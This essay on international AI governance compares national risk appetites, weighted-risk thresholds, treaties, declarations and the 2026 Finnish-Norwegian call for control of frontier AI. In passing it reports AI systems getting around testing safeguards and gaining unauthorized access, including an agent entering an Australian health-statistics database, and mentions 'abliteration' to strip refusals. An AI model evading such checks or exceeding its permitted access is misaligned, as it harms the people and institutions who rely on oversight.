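# National values, risk appetites and a global framework for AI safety and information integrity

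## What a shared framework would cover, and what values and risk appetite mean

Governments are trying to agree on common rules for generative AI, the systems that produce text, images, audio, video or code on request. They disagree about which harms matter most, how much risk to accept, and who may judge whether content is harmful. Two statements from September 2026 show how far apart they can be. On the 21st, leaders and foreign ministers of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which calls for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Later that week, Nigeria's delegation told the UN General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia" (*Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly*, Premium Times, 2026).

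Anyone who wants both groups inside one framework has to decide what it will cover. They also have to recognize that two governments can reach opposite decisions from the same evidence without either making a mistake.

### Safety and information integrity

The core meaning of "AI safety" is fairly stable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research survey that more than 100 experts helped produce, calls a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. Misuse includes fraud, fake intimate images, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunction ranges from everyday unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, to loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The report also covers wider social harms, which it calls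 systemic risks, such as job losses and weaker critical thinking among people who rely heavily on AI. These harms come from millions of people using systems that may be working as intended, so they don't fit neatly under a definition based on misuse and malfunction, but most discussions of safety include them.

The term's scope varies. The 2025 edition of the same survey covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition left them out to concentrate on risks at the frontier. The EU's AI Act also uses "systemic risk" in a second sense, to mean large-scale harm from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Two delegations could therefore promise to "address systemic risks" when one means unemployment and the other means bioweapons.

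Information integrity is the condition in which people can find accurate information, tell where it came from and speak freely. States dispute what protecting it requires, partly because these aims can conflict. An official who cares most about accuracy may want false posts taken down, while one who cares most about free speech may want officials to have no such power. The United Nations, in its *Global Principles for Information Integrity* (2024), describes "a pluralistic information space" that supports human rights, peace and a sustainable future, and says this integrity is achievable "only with an independent, free and pluralistic media". A government that controls its press would find it hard to accept that last condition, though it might sign a text about accuracy. Bot Populi's critique, *UN Global Principles on Information Integrity*, calls information integrity "a highly contested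 term" and points out that an earlier UN policy brief defined it more narrowly.

Diplomats still often put the two subjects in one text, with some reason, because both involve the same systems. A scam that uses a cloned voice to take a pensioner's savings, for example, is both a safety problem and an information problem. According to the UN principles, generative AI lets people create risks to information spaces at scale and at minimal cost, with content that can be believable and hard to detect. Bengio and colleagues classify "influence and manipulation" as misuse, alongside cyberattacks. In the experiments they review, AI-written content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing does.

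UN mandates also support a broad framework. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* is open to every government, and its proposed agenda covers the social, ethical, cultural and linguistic effects of AI as well as safe and secure systems. The first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI covered both security and information, according to UN News's *‘The science is here’* (2026). The panel links persuasive AI content to "a gradual erosion of information integrity", in a passage quoted in The Sociable's *AI erodes information integrity, weakens shared reality required for public trust*. A broad framework would probably also attract more governments, since a delegation with little interest in loss of control may care a great deal about forged videos of its president.

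Still, a framework need not cover AI safety and information integrity together. Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. It singles out cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, growing autonomy and loss of control as dangers, but does not mention disinformation.

### Three parts of a national decision

When a government decides whether to allow an AI system, it makes three judgements, usually without separating them.

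1. The *risk estimate* is a judgement of how likely a harm is and how large it would be. Bengio and colleagues define risk in just this way, as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity.
2. *Values*, in the sense that matters here, are the weights a government gives to different kinds of harm: how bad a disrupted election is, for example, compared with a chemical accident.
3. *Risk appetite* is how much expected harm a government will accept in return for expected benefit. It shows up in practice as an *acceptance threshold*, the level of estimated risk above which the government forbids or restricts a system.

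A simple formula holds the three together. For each harm, let p be its yearly probability, s its severity and w the weight the government attaches to it. The weighted risk is

R = w₁p₁s₁ + w₂p₂s₂ + …

and the government restricts the system if R is greater than its threshold, T. Scientists can help with p and with much of s. They have no special authority over w or T.

Suppose two regulators agree on all the facts about a system, and both estimate that it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious accident each year. Regulator A accepts risks of up to 1 in 1,000 and allows the system, while Regulator B accepts risks of only up to 1 in 100,000 and refuses it. More research may not resolve their disagreement, because the estimate would have to rise more than tenfold for A to refuse the system or fall at least tenfold for B to allow it.

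Two other regulators, C and D, share a threshold of 10 in 10,000 and consider a second harm as well. Both estimate a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of the accident and a 20 in 10,000 chance that AI-made fakes disrupt a national election. C counts a disrupted election as a tenth as bad as the accident, so its total is 1 + 2 = 3 in 10,000, and it allows the system. D counts the two as equally bad, so its total is 1 + 20 = 21 in 10,000, and it refuses. An observer who saw only the two decisions would probably conclude that D was more cautious, even though both regulators have the same appetite for risk.

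Evidence could make more difference in this second case. If better studies lowered the election estimate from 20 to 9 in 10,000, D's total would fall to 10 and D would allow the system without changing its values. So whether a disagreement about values blocks a common decision depends on how far the total is from the threshold.

One complication is that regulators may count risk differently. Bengio and colleagues report that some AI companies describe their tolerance in terms of marginal risk, meaning the risk a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Suppose that products already on sale account for 9.5 of the 10 in 100,000 that worried Regulator B. The new system then adds 0.5 in 100,000, and B would approve it if it looked only at that addition. Two governments could therefore write the same limit into law and still disagree about which products to allow,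 because one counts total risk and the other counts only added risk.

Risk appetite also depends on the benefit a government expects in return, so one government may have several thresholds. It might tolerate far more risk from a system that reads chest scans in districts with no radiologist than from one that writes advertisements. A country with few doctors may accept a risk that a country with many doctors rejects, even if both give every harm the same weight.

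Risk estimates can differ between countries without any of them being wrong. Bengio and colleagues estimate that over half the population uses AI in some countries, and probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A flaw that appears once in a million conversations is a bigger problem where people have more conversations with AI. But a country with weak cyber defences may suffer more from an attack than one with strong defences and heavier AI use. According to the survey, researchers know too little about how these risks vary by region, so governments' estimates involve a good deal of guesswork.

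Real decisions also rarely come with numbers. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage risk as their models improve. According to Bengio and colleagues, these typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power. Some do contain numbers, but these are scores on capability tests, which measure what a model can do, not how likely it is to hurt anyone. The frameworks also cover different harms. Nvidia's includes persuasion and manipulation, and unlawful discrimination at scale, while OpenAI's covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. This might reflect different weights, but it might equally reflect different estimates, or a view that some other policy already deals with manipulation.

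Government positions are ambiguous in the same way. A government that calls others' caution "paranoia" may think they overestimate the danger, or it may accept the danger for the sake of the benefits. One that demands testing may think the risk is high, or it may tolerate little risk. A government may also describe its commercial or strategic interests as values.

### What form a framework could take

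International agreements on AI come in four main forms, and they do not all bear on the same part of the decision.

A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. It can set a common threshold or only require each party to set its own. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in 2024.

A political declaration records what its signatories intend. It can be ready in weeks, and companies can sign it alongside governments, as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI did in Paris. But its terms are loose. In the Paris text, developers commit to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting their models down, but they promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text has no ratification procedure or penalties. Governments with different risk thresholds can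 sign such a document without comparing them. The G7, a group of large advanced economies, works mainly through such declarations. Its 2026 talks covered child safety, supply chains and the sharing of incident reports, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, maintains non-binding AI principles.

Technical standards are more specific. They set out how to test a model, classify an incident or label a piece of content, so that results from one country can be interpreted in another. Companies follow them voluntarily unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires it. Guidance can also gain weight from a law, as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does by giving companies detailed help in complying with duties that the AI Act already imposes. The International Organization for Standardization,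 a federation of national standards bodies, publishes standards for AI management, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government institutes that test advanced models. Standards are well suited to setting out an agreed way to measure p. They can also include a judgement about acceptable risk, in the form of a pass mark.

In a shared scientific assessment, experts from many countries set out what researchers know. The *International AI Safety Report* has an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, Nigeria and the EU; the printed list does not include the United States. The report makes no policy recommendations. The UN's counterpart, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members and issues an annual report, according to Leila Minkara of the UN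 Information Center in Washington. The panel released preliminary findings in July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects its first comprehensive report in 2027. Work of this kind can narrow a dispute about estimates, but Regulators A and B would accept all of its findings and still disagree.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a place for discussion, so it falls outside these forms. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The outcome was the co-chairs' summary of the discussion.

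Negotiators can combine the forms, as the Paris signatories plan to do. Their declaration calls for common technical standards and a public repository of test results. The main positions differ on what the combination should achieve. Supporters of binding rules for all argue that the most dangerous AI systems can harm people anywhere, so every country should be under the same enforceable safety requirements. Those who would leave the rules to each nation hold that a government answers to its own people, and that no outside body should decide what risks they may run or what they may say. A third group puts access and an equal voice first. It argues that countries lacking computing power, skills and influence should gain a fair share of them before anyone asks them to accept limits that others have drafted. Advocates of a common minimum with national discretion want a short list of duties that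 binds every country and leaves each free to set stricter rules.

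## The case for one set of binding safety rules

The strongest case for binding rules concerns harms that no country could contain within its borders. If someone used an AI model to engineer a pandemic, people would die in countries that had banned the model as well as in the one that had allowed it. A government's appetite for such risks is therefore not purely its own business, because it is accepting them on behalf of people in other countries too. This argument doesn't require every country to treat every AI harm alike.

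Differences in values also matter less for harms on this scale. Governments disagree about how bad a mocking deepfake of a president is, but they hardly disagree about how bad a pandemic would be. For a pandemic, w in the earlier formula is high in every country. A common limit for a few extreme harms could therefore leave most national differences in place.

### What Finland and Norway asked for

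Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports an argument that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, made a few days before he and Finland's president launched their call. He argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. The comparison fits the danger better than the remedy, because Norway can control arms makers on its own soil, but the leading AI companies are mostly American and Chinese.

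The leaders cited recent incidents in which AI systems got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems, according to the text on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. They made requests of companies, governments and the UN's members.

Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. An evaluator who can only type questions into a finished product may miss what the model can do without its safeguards. It is unclear who would make the testing compulsory, who would approve the evaluators, or what would happen to a model that failed. A government could therefore read the "mandatory" clause as a promise to legislate, while a company could read it as a request for a strict internal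 policy.

The leaders wanted governments and regional organisations to establish common standards and a shared way of reporting serious safety failures. They also wanted every region to have scientific expertise and evaluations it could trust. This last request probably makes the call more likely to succeed outside Europe, since a country can't enforce a testing rule if nobody there can run the tests or interpret the results.

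Finally, UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that builds on existing mechanisms. It would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, meaning a level of ability that triggers a response. One such threshold might be the ability to guide a beginner through making a pathogen, though the leaders gave no examples or numbers. A Norwegian news agency's summary, which appears in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026), is sterner than the official English wording because it describes a body that could summon states that cross the limits. The English version calls for states to meet when a model crosses a threshold, without accusing any of them.

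Two governments could agree at an emergency meeting that a model had crossed a capability threshold but disagree about whether the risk was acceptable, so that one allowed the model and the other banned it. To prevent that, the institution would need the power to set a common limit, which the leaders did not propose.

Press counts of the signatories differ. The official launch list has 22 names, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The names therefore represent 20 countries plus the Commission: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain, Moldova, Türkiye, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Australia and Canada. The Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic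 of Finland, 2026), has the same totals. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries plus the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The difference could be a miscount or a late signature, since the call stayed open. By 2 November about 30 countries had signed, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

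The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India are not on the official launch list. In November, the UK, France and Japan did sign the Paris declaration, which mentions the call among earlier efforts. But the declaration, as published by Government.nl, refers to standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", which falls short of accepting an international body.

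### From a call to a treaty

Türkiye signed the call and wants to go further. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan told the UN General Assembly that it was "long overdue now to establish a common international legal framework for AI". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that he urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention. A convention could turn the call's requests into law.

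Campaigners had asked for something similar a year earlier. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, signed by more than 200 prominent figures, urged governments to agree on firm prohibitions by the end of 2026. Signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and the former Irish president Mary Robinson, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* reports that they wanted any agreement to have a clear list of prohibitions, auditable ways of checking compliance and an independent oversight body. They offered examples of prohibitions but left the list to governments.

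Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* divides the examples into AI usage and AI behaviour. Usage covers what people do with AI, such as controlling lethal weapons or impersonating someone. Behaviour covers what a system can do itself, such as developing chemical weapons or replicating without human oversight. Behaviour is probably easier to put under one rule, because evaluators can test for it before release. A ban on impersonation depends on what millions of users do after release and on whether national courts count satire as impersonation.

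The campaigners also listed widespread disinformation and systematic human rights violations among the dangers. Governments define both very differently, so prohibiting them would revive the disputes over values that a narrow list avoids. The campaigners planned for governments to define the red lines, scientists to develop verifiable standards, and global forums to endorse them by 2026, with a binding treaty to follow. With less than a month of 2026 left, governments have not agreed on the red lines.

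The UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would make AI central to the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the main AI powers, among them the US, China and India. Jahangir and Hendrix describe his aim as a single set of global principles and standards. But global principles can be non-binding, and each government can apply them in its own way. In November, British and Norwegian ministers used the UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to promise to promote "more complementary and interoperable" AI governance. Interoperable rules work together without having to be the same, and the statement creates no legal obligations.

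### The premises

The argument for binding everyone has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The worst harms from AI cross borders.
2. Companies can move dangerous work to wherever the rules are laxest, and states can attract them by relaxing their own rules.
3. Voluntary promises lapse when competition makes them expensive to keep.
4. So, for the worst harms, every country should be under the same enforceable obligations.

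The first premise, that AI risks can cross borders, is the most secure. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal for a treaty, gives the examples of intentional misuse that causes widespread harm and the loss of human control over autonomous systems. It concludes that governments may be unable to keep their own citizens safe from such risks without cooperating. More ordinary harms cross borders too. The Norwegian government's speech *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process* describes AI-enabled fraud as a problem that Norway cannot handle alone. But countries can cooperate against fraud by sharing evidence and freezing accounts while keeping different AI laws. The first premise therefore shows that countries need to cooperate, but the other premises are needed to show that they must accept identical duties. The amount of harm that one country's decision causes to people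 in another, called the spillover, also varies from risk to risk.

On the second premise, the evidence that states compete for companies is clearer than the evidence that companies move. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, told the General Assembly that his country would commit not to regulate pre-emptively, limit liability for companies operating with AI agents, and offer tax incentives. The EU warned in Geneva against this kind of race to the bottom. Companies also have reasons not to move. A frontier developer needs chips, electricity, engineers and customers, and a company that moves to Buenos Aires must still obey German law when it sells in Germany. The premise is strongest for work that needs no foreign customers, such as training a model for use inside the company.

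The third premise is about incentives. Suppose two companies, X and Y, can each delay a new model by three months to test it properly. The table gives invented profits, with X's first in each pair.

| | Y tests | Y skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **X tests** | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| **X skips testing** | 12, 5 | 8, 8 |

Companies X and Y earn 10 each if both test and 8 each if both skip testing, so both would prefer the first outcome. But if Y tests, X earns 12 by skipping and 10 by testing. If Y skips, X earns 8 by skipping and 5 by testing. X therefore earns more by skipping whatever Y does, and the same is true for Y. Both end up skipping, even if they sincerely promised to test. A fine of more than 3 for skipping would make testing more profitable in every case. Both companies would then earn 10, so they might welcome the law.

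Some employees of AI companies have asked for roughly this kind of help, urging the US government to support international efforts to manage rapid AI progress, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They feared that automated AI research could make capabilities grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.

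Governments feel the same pressure, including those that signed the call. The Netherlands supports international agreements on the risks of advanced models, but its AI strategy also lists competitiveness and greater AI sovereignty among the country's main objectives, according to a summary by NL Digital Government.

The example depends on its numbers. If hospitals and banks bought only tested models, a company that skipped testing would lose sales, and promises might hold without a treaty. This seems plausible for products with careful buyers, but much less so for a model that a company uses privately to speed up its own research, because no customer is checking it.

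### What nuclear inspection can and can't teach

A body that sets standards and enables verification is comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The comparison supports the claim that rivals who distrust each other can accept routine inspections by a technical agency. It also supports the call's pairing of oversight with access, because the IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology for medicine and power, which gives poorer members something in return for the inspections.

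The difficulty is in what inspectors would count. Nuclear inspectors work partly like auditors:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 15 kg. It should have 105 kg. If inspectors measure 97 kg, then 8 kg is missing, apart from any measurement error. That is the amount at which the IAEA says it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb.

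The same calculation cannot detect copying of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Copying leaves the original in place, so the closing stock is still correct. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. When a developer publishes weights openly, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. The Paris signatories acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", a way of altering a model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, but they also wanted to preserve the benefits of open weights.

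Inspectors could still count chips, because training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised processors in data centres that use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide. An AI agency could therefore do its most useful work before and during training. Unlike the quantity of plutonium needed for a bomb, which is fairly stable, the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls as methods improve, so the agency would have to revise its limits constantly.

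The nuclear system is also a poor precedent for equal obligations. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, five nuclear-armed states, including the US and China, do not have to accept the full inspections required of all other parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. An AI treaty on the same lines would exempt the countries that build frontier models from rules that bind all the others.

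### Rules without the United States and China

That is also the main objection to the call as it stands. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, told Eriksen that a signature from Støre or another leader does not control what an American company develops. Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, pointed out that the call is not backed by a treaty, obligations or sanctions, and described it as a promise to want to make rules.

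Turning it into law among the present signatories might not help much. Suppose Y's government imposes the fine and X's does not. Y now tests, X still skips testing, and their profits go from 8 each to 12 for X and 5 for Y. X's untested model is still released worldwide, and Y has less money to compete with. Goodwin's complaint that Europe turns to regulation before innovation is partly about this outcome. The US government has so far refused to accept international control of AI, and Semafor called it unlikely that either Washington or Beijing would slow down for the sake of red lines.

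Støre accepts much of this. He acknowledges that international control can't succeed unless the US and China take part, and the call addresses its third request to all UN members, including them. There is some precedent for getting both to sign. In 2023, as Hirdaramani describes in *The UK’s AI Safety Summit*, they joined 26 other countries and the EU at Bletchley Park in agreeing to cooperate on frontier AI risks. Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, said that any serious safety strategy had to begin with all the leading AI powers. It is much easier, though, to get countries to cooperate on identifying risks than to get them to accept inspections.

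Waiting for every country to agree also has drawbacks. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes how including every country gives the UN's Global Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. A smaller group could write stricter rules sooner and let others join. The number of countries backing the call has already grown from 20 to about 30.

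Supporters can also argue that if the signatories required proper testing for every model sold in their countries, the rule would reach American and Chinese companies without the consent of the American or Chinese government. In the example, where Y's government already makes it test, X would start testing once skipping tests cost it more than 2 in lost sales. Germany, Canada, Australia and Spain are together a large market, so companies that sell there would have some reason to comply. A developer that gives its model weights away would have much less reason, and one that keeps its best model for internal use would have almost none. Those developers will probably test only if their own governments make them.

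## The case for leaving the rules to each nation

Most of those developers are American, and the US government doesn't want an international body deciding what they must do. It has commercial reasons for this, but the argument for national control doesn't depend on them. Scientific evidence can't settle how much risk a country should accept. Supporters of national control think that decision belongs to the people who will live with the results, acting through a government they can vote out. Voters in Kenya or Canada would have no practical way to dismiss the staff of a global regulator.

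### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

Two days after Finland and Norway launched their call, France used its turn as president of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI makes it easier to get knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That would make AI a matter of international security, and so part of the Council's responsibility.

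Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His objection leaves room for talks that carry no authority. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), he said that worries about control did not justify pausing development or constraining it with a new global structure, and he offered allies and partners a share of the benefits. President Trump had been blunter the day before. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the US was ahead of China "by a lot" and would keep it that way.

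Kratsios had given fuller reasons in New Delhi in February. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that AI governance must serve particular people's needs, "and so it must be local". He also said that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy, presumably because of the cost of compliance. A $5 million safety assessment would be a negligible expense for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but it could bankrupt a start-up. Finally, he argued that rules made in the name of safety can centralise power and make tyranny easier. He still supported some regulation, including a national framework that protects children and prevents censorship, among other things, with separate rules for particular sectors and uses.

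He also warned that AI could go the way of nuclear power, which in his view fear had left undeveloped for decades. Supporters of binding rules like the same comparison because nuclear power is subject to international inspection. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors, while Germany shut its last ones in 2023, yet both accept that inspection. National politics explains the difference much better than global governance does, which weakens the comparison as an argument against a global body.

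Other governments defended national choice at the same meeting. Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that international dialogue should rest on consensus between governments, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. China's ambassador said that every country should be free to choose its AI technology. But a government can evidently defend national choice without sharing Washington's hostility to global institutions, since Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that the US and China remain divided over whether AI needs global guardrails.

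### Innovation, liberty and sovereignty

The American case is mainly that restrictive rules delay useful technology. Milei, Argentina's president, gave a different reason for promising not to regulate pre-emptively. He said that giving governments control over AI innovation meant giving some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". This argument from liberty would apply even if regulation didn't delay useful technology. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, argued from sovereignty. He defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models and plans for using them that fit its goals, as Jahangir and Hendrix report.

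These arguments all count against a strict global regulator, but they lead to different conclusions in other cases. One such case is a national law that requires a licence to release an advanced model. Another is a treaty that forbids all countries to pass such laws.

| Argument | National licensing law | Treaty forbidding licensing laws |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Against, if it slows useful work | For, if it speeds up useful work |
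| Liberty | Against | For |
| Sovereignty | Each nation may choose | Against |

Of the three arguments, only the one from sovereignty supports leaving the rules to each nation regardless of what it decides. It supports the EU's right to pass its AI Act as much as Argentina's right to offer tax incentives. Someone who cares mainly about innovation or liberty has no reason to like a strict law more because a national parliament passed it. Kratsios used all three arguments in New Delhi, despite the tension between them. He defended national self-determination, but warned other governments not to use it to build regulatory regimes that would sacrifice their capacity to innovate.

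### Rules as experiments

Another argument for national control is practical and doesn't depend on anyone's rights. If governments adopt different rules, they can compare results, and one government's mistake isn't copied everywhere. The American judge Louis Brandeis made a well-known version of this argument about US states in 1932, writing that a single state could act as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

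Suppose ten countries of equal size need a rule for AI tutors in schools. Each has a 30% chance of choosing a bad rule, which would cause it 10 units of harm a year. If they choose independently, an average of three choose badly, and the total harm averages 30 units a year. If they choose one rule together and are just as likely to choose badly, there is a 30% chance of 100 units of harm a year, and the average is again 30.

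Separate rules do not reduce the average harm in the first year. They help later because countries can compare results, which they could not do under a common rule, and copy a rule that worked. If each of ten countries independently has a 30% chance of choosing badly, the chance that all ten do is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, so there is almost always a good rule to copy.

Ten governments that pooled their experts might well choose better than any one of them alone. If that cut the chance of error to 10%, the common rule would cause an average loss of 10 units a year for as long as any mistake went unnoticed. Separate rules would cause a loss of 30 units in the first year and none afterwards, if every country then copied a good one. The total losses would be equal after three years, and separate rules would have the lower total from the fourth. Real governments learn more slowly than that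 and are often reluctant to copy a rival.

The EU has put off the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, according to Brookings. Japan and Brazil can treat this as something like an experiment and study the reasons for the delay without having been bound by the original timetable.

Elections also let countries correct mistakes. President Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on returning to office in January 2025. Some of the tasks in Trump's own order of June 2026 resemble those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). American policy thus changed direction and partly changed back in less time than many treaties take to negotiate. Such reversals may be hard on companies, but they allow a country to drop a bad rule. This argument doesn't apply to governments that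 voters can't remove.

International rules tend to be slow to agree and hard to change. Bengio and colleagues, who favour neither side, acknowledge that acting on thin evidence can entrench measures that don't work, although waiting can leave people exposed. A treaty makes the first danger worse, because amending it usually takes the agreement of many governments. The UN's scientific panel found that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, they would grow somewhere between 35-fold and 500-fold over three years of negotiation, and the finished treaty could easily cover systems that nobody uses any more. National laws can also fall out of date, but each legislature can revise its own without waiting for the others.

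Countries can learn much less from the experiment about rare disasters. If each of the ten countries had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophic AI accident, the chance of even one accident among them in ten years would be about 1%. A reckless country and a careful one would almost certainly have the same record, so the others couldn't tell whose rule to copy.

### Voluntary access and chosen partners

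The US offers voluntary cooperation at home and agreements with partners it chooses as an alternative to a global regulator. Trump's June order, Executive Order 14409, covers the domestic part. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask for that decision while still building a model. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose these partners together, and early access helps the partners strengthen their defences.

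The developer can decline at any stage. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing or pre-clearance, so officials who found something alarming on day 10 could not use the order to stop a release on day 31. The government has other powers, and in June it restricted two Anthropic models. In the earlier formula, officials get a better estimate of p for one kind of harm, but the developer still sets T. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers stay out, if the definition of a covered model is narrow, or if the review is too short. The definition already looks narrow because it depends on cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking.

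A separate testing centre in the US standards agency has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Brookings says it is unclear whether the order's access scheme will connect with the centre's work.

Abroad, the United States works mainly through Pax Silica, a group that the State Department launched in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 by Brookings' count. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Bean reports complaints that the group is unfocused, centres on the US and leaves out Canada and Mexico, but still defends it as well placed.

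At the same summit, the US and 34 others signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It supports "a pro-growth regulatory environment" and joint work on energy, minerals and chips, but imposes no duty to test a model, report an incident or compensate anyone. It is still a shared position on how governments should regulate, so the US evidently doesn't object to international agreement on regulation when the agreement is voluntary and permissive. American support for the declaration at the New Delhi summit, reported in Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), suggests the same.

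Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told the June summit that countries should aim for "innovation sovereignty", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). By this he meant the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, rather than control over every layer of the technology. A country could meet this standard while running almost entirely on American chips and software. Jaishankar's version of sovereignty gives more weight to a country having its own models.

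Some governments see no conflict between these partnerships and international rules. Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan all joined Pax Silica in June and were among the first to sign the Finnish-Norwegian call in September.

### Harm to people who had no vote

Brandeis's laboratory argument assumes that an experiment poses no risk to anyone else. Suppose instead that a bad rule in any one of the ten countries would let someone release a pathogen that reached them all. If each country chooses separately, with a 30% chance of choosing badly, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. With a common rule, it is still 30%. Variety limits the damage when harm stays within one country, but when harm spreads, it exposes each country to the mistakes of the other nine.

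A government also can't consent to a risk on behalf of foreigners. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister revealed on the day of the Council meeting that an OpenAI agent had got into an official database of health statistics. Australians can vote out their government, but it doesn't set the rules for OpenAI's work in California. Kratsios boasted in New Delhi that more than three quarters of the billion people on leading American AI platforms live outside the US. Their governments can ban or restrict a product that their citizens use, but they can't do the same to an agent that breaks in from abroad. Bengio made this point when he told the Council that it faced a threat "that none can contain alone".

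Defenders of national control can answer that injured people should be able to sue. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million loss abroad from 1% to 0.2%. The precaution prevents an average loss of $4 million a year, so a developer that had to pay for the damage would take it even if no treaty required it. But if the law capped its liability at $100 million, the precaution would save the developer an average of only $0.8 million a year, which is less than it costs. Milei's offer of limited liability therefore weakens one of his own side's best replies. Liability also doesn't help once the damage exceeds what a company is worth, as it would in a pandemic.

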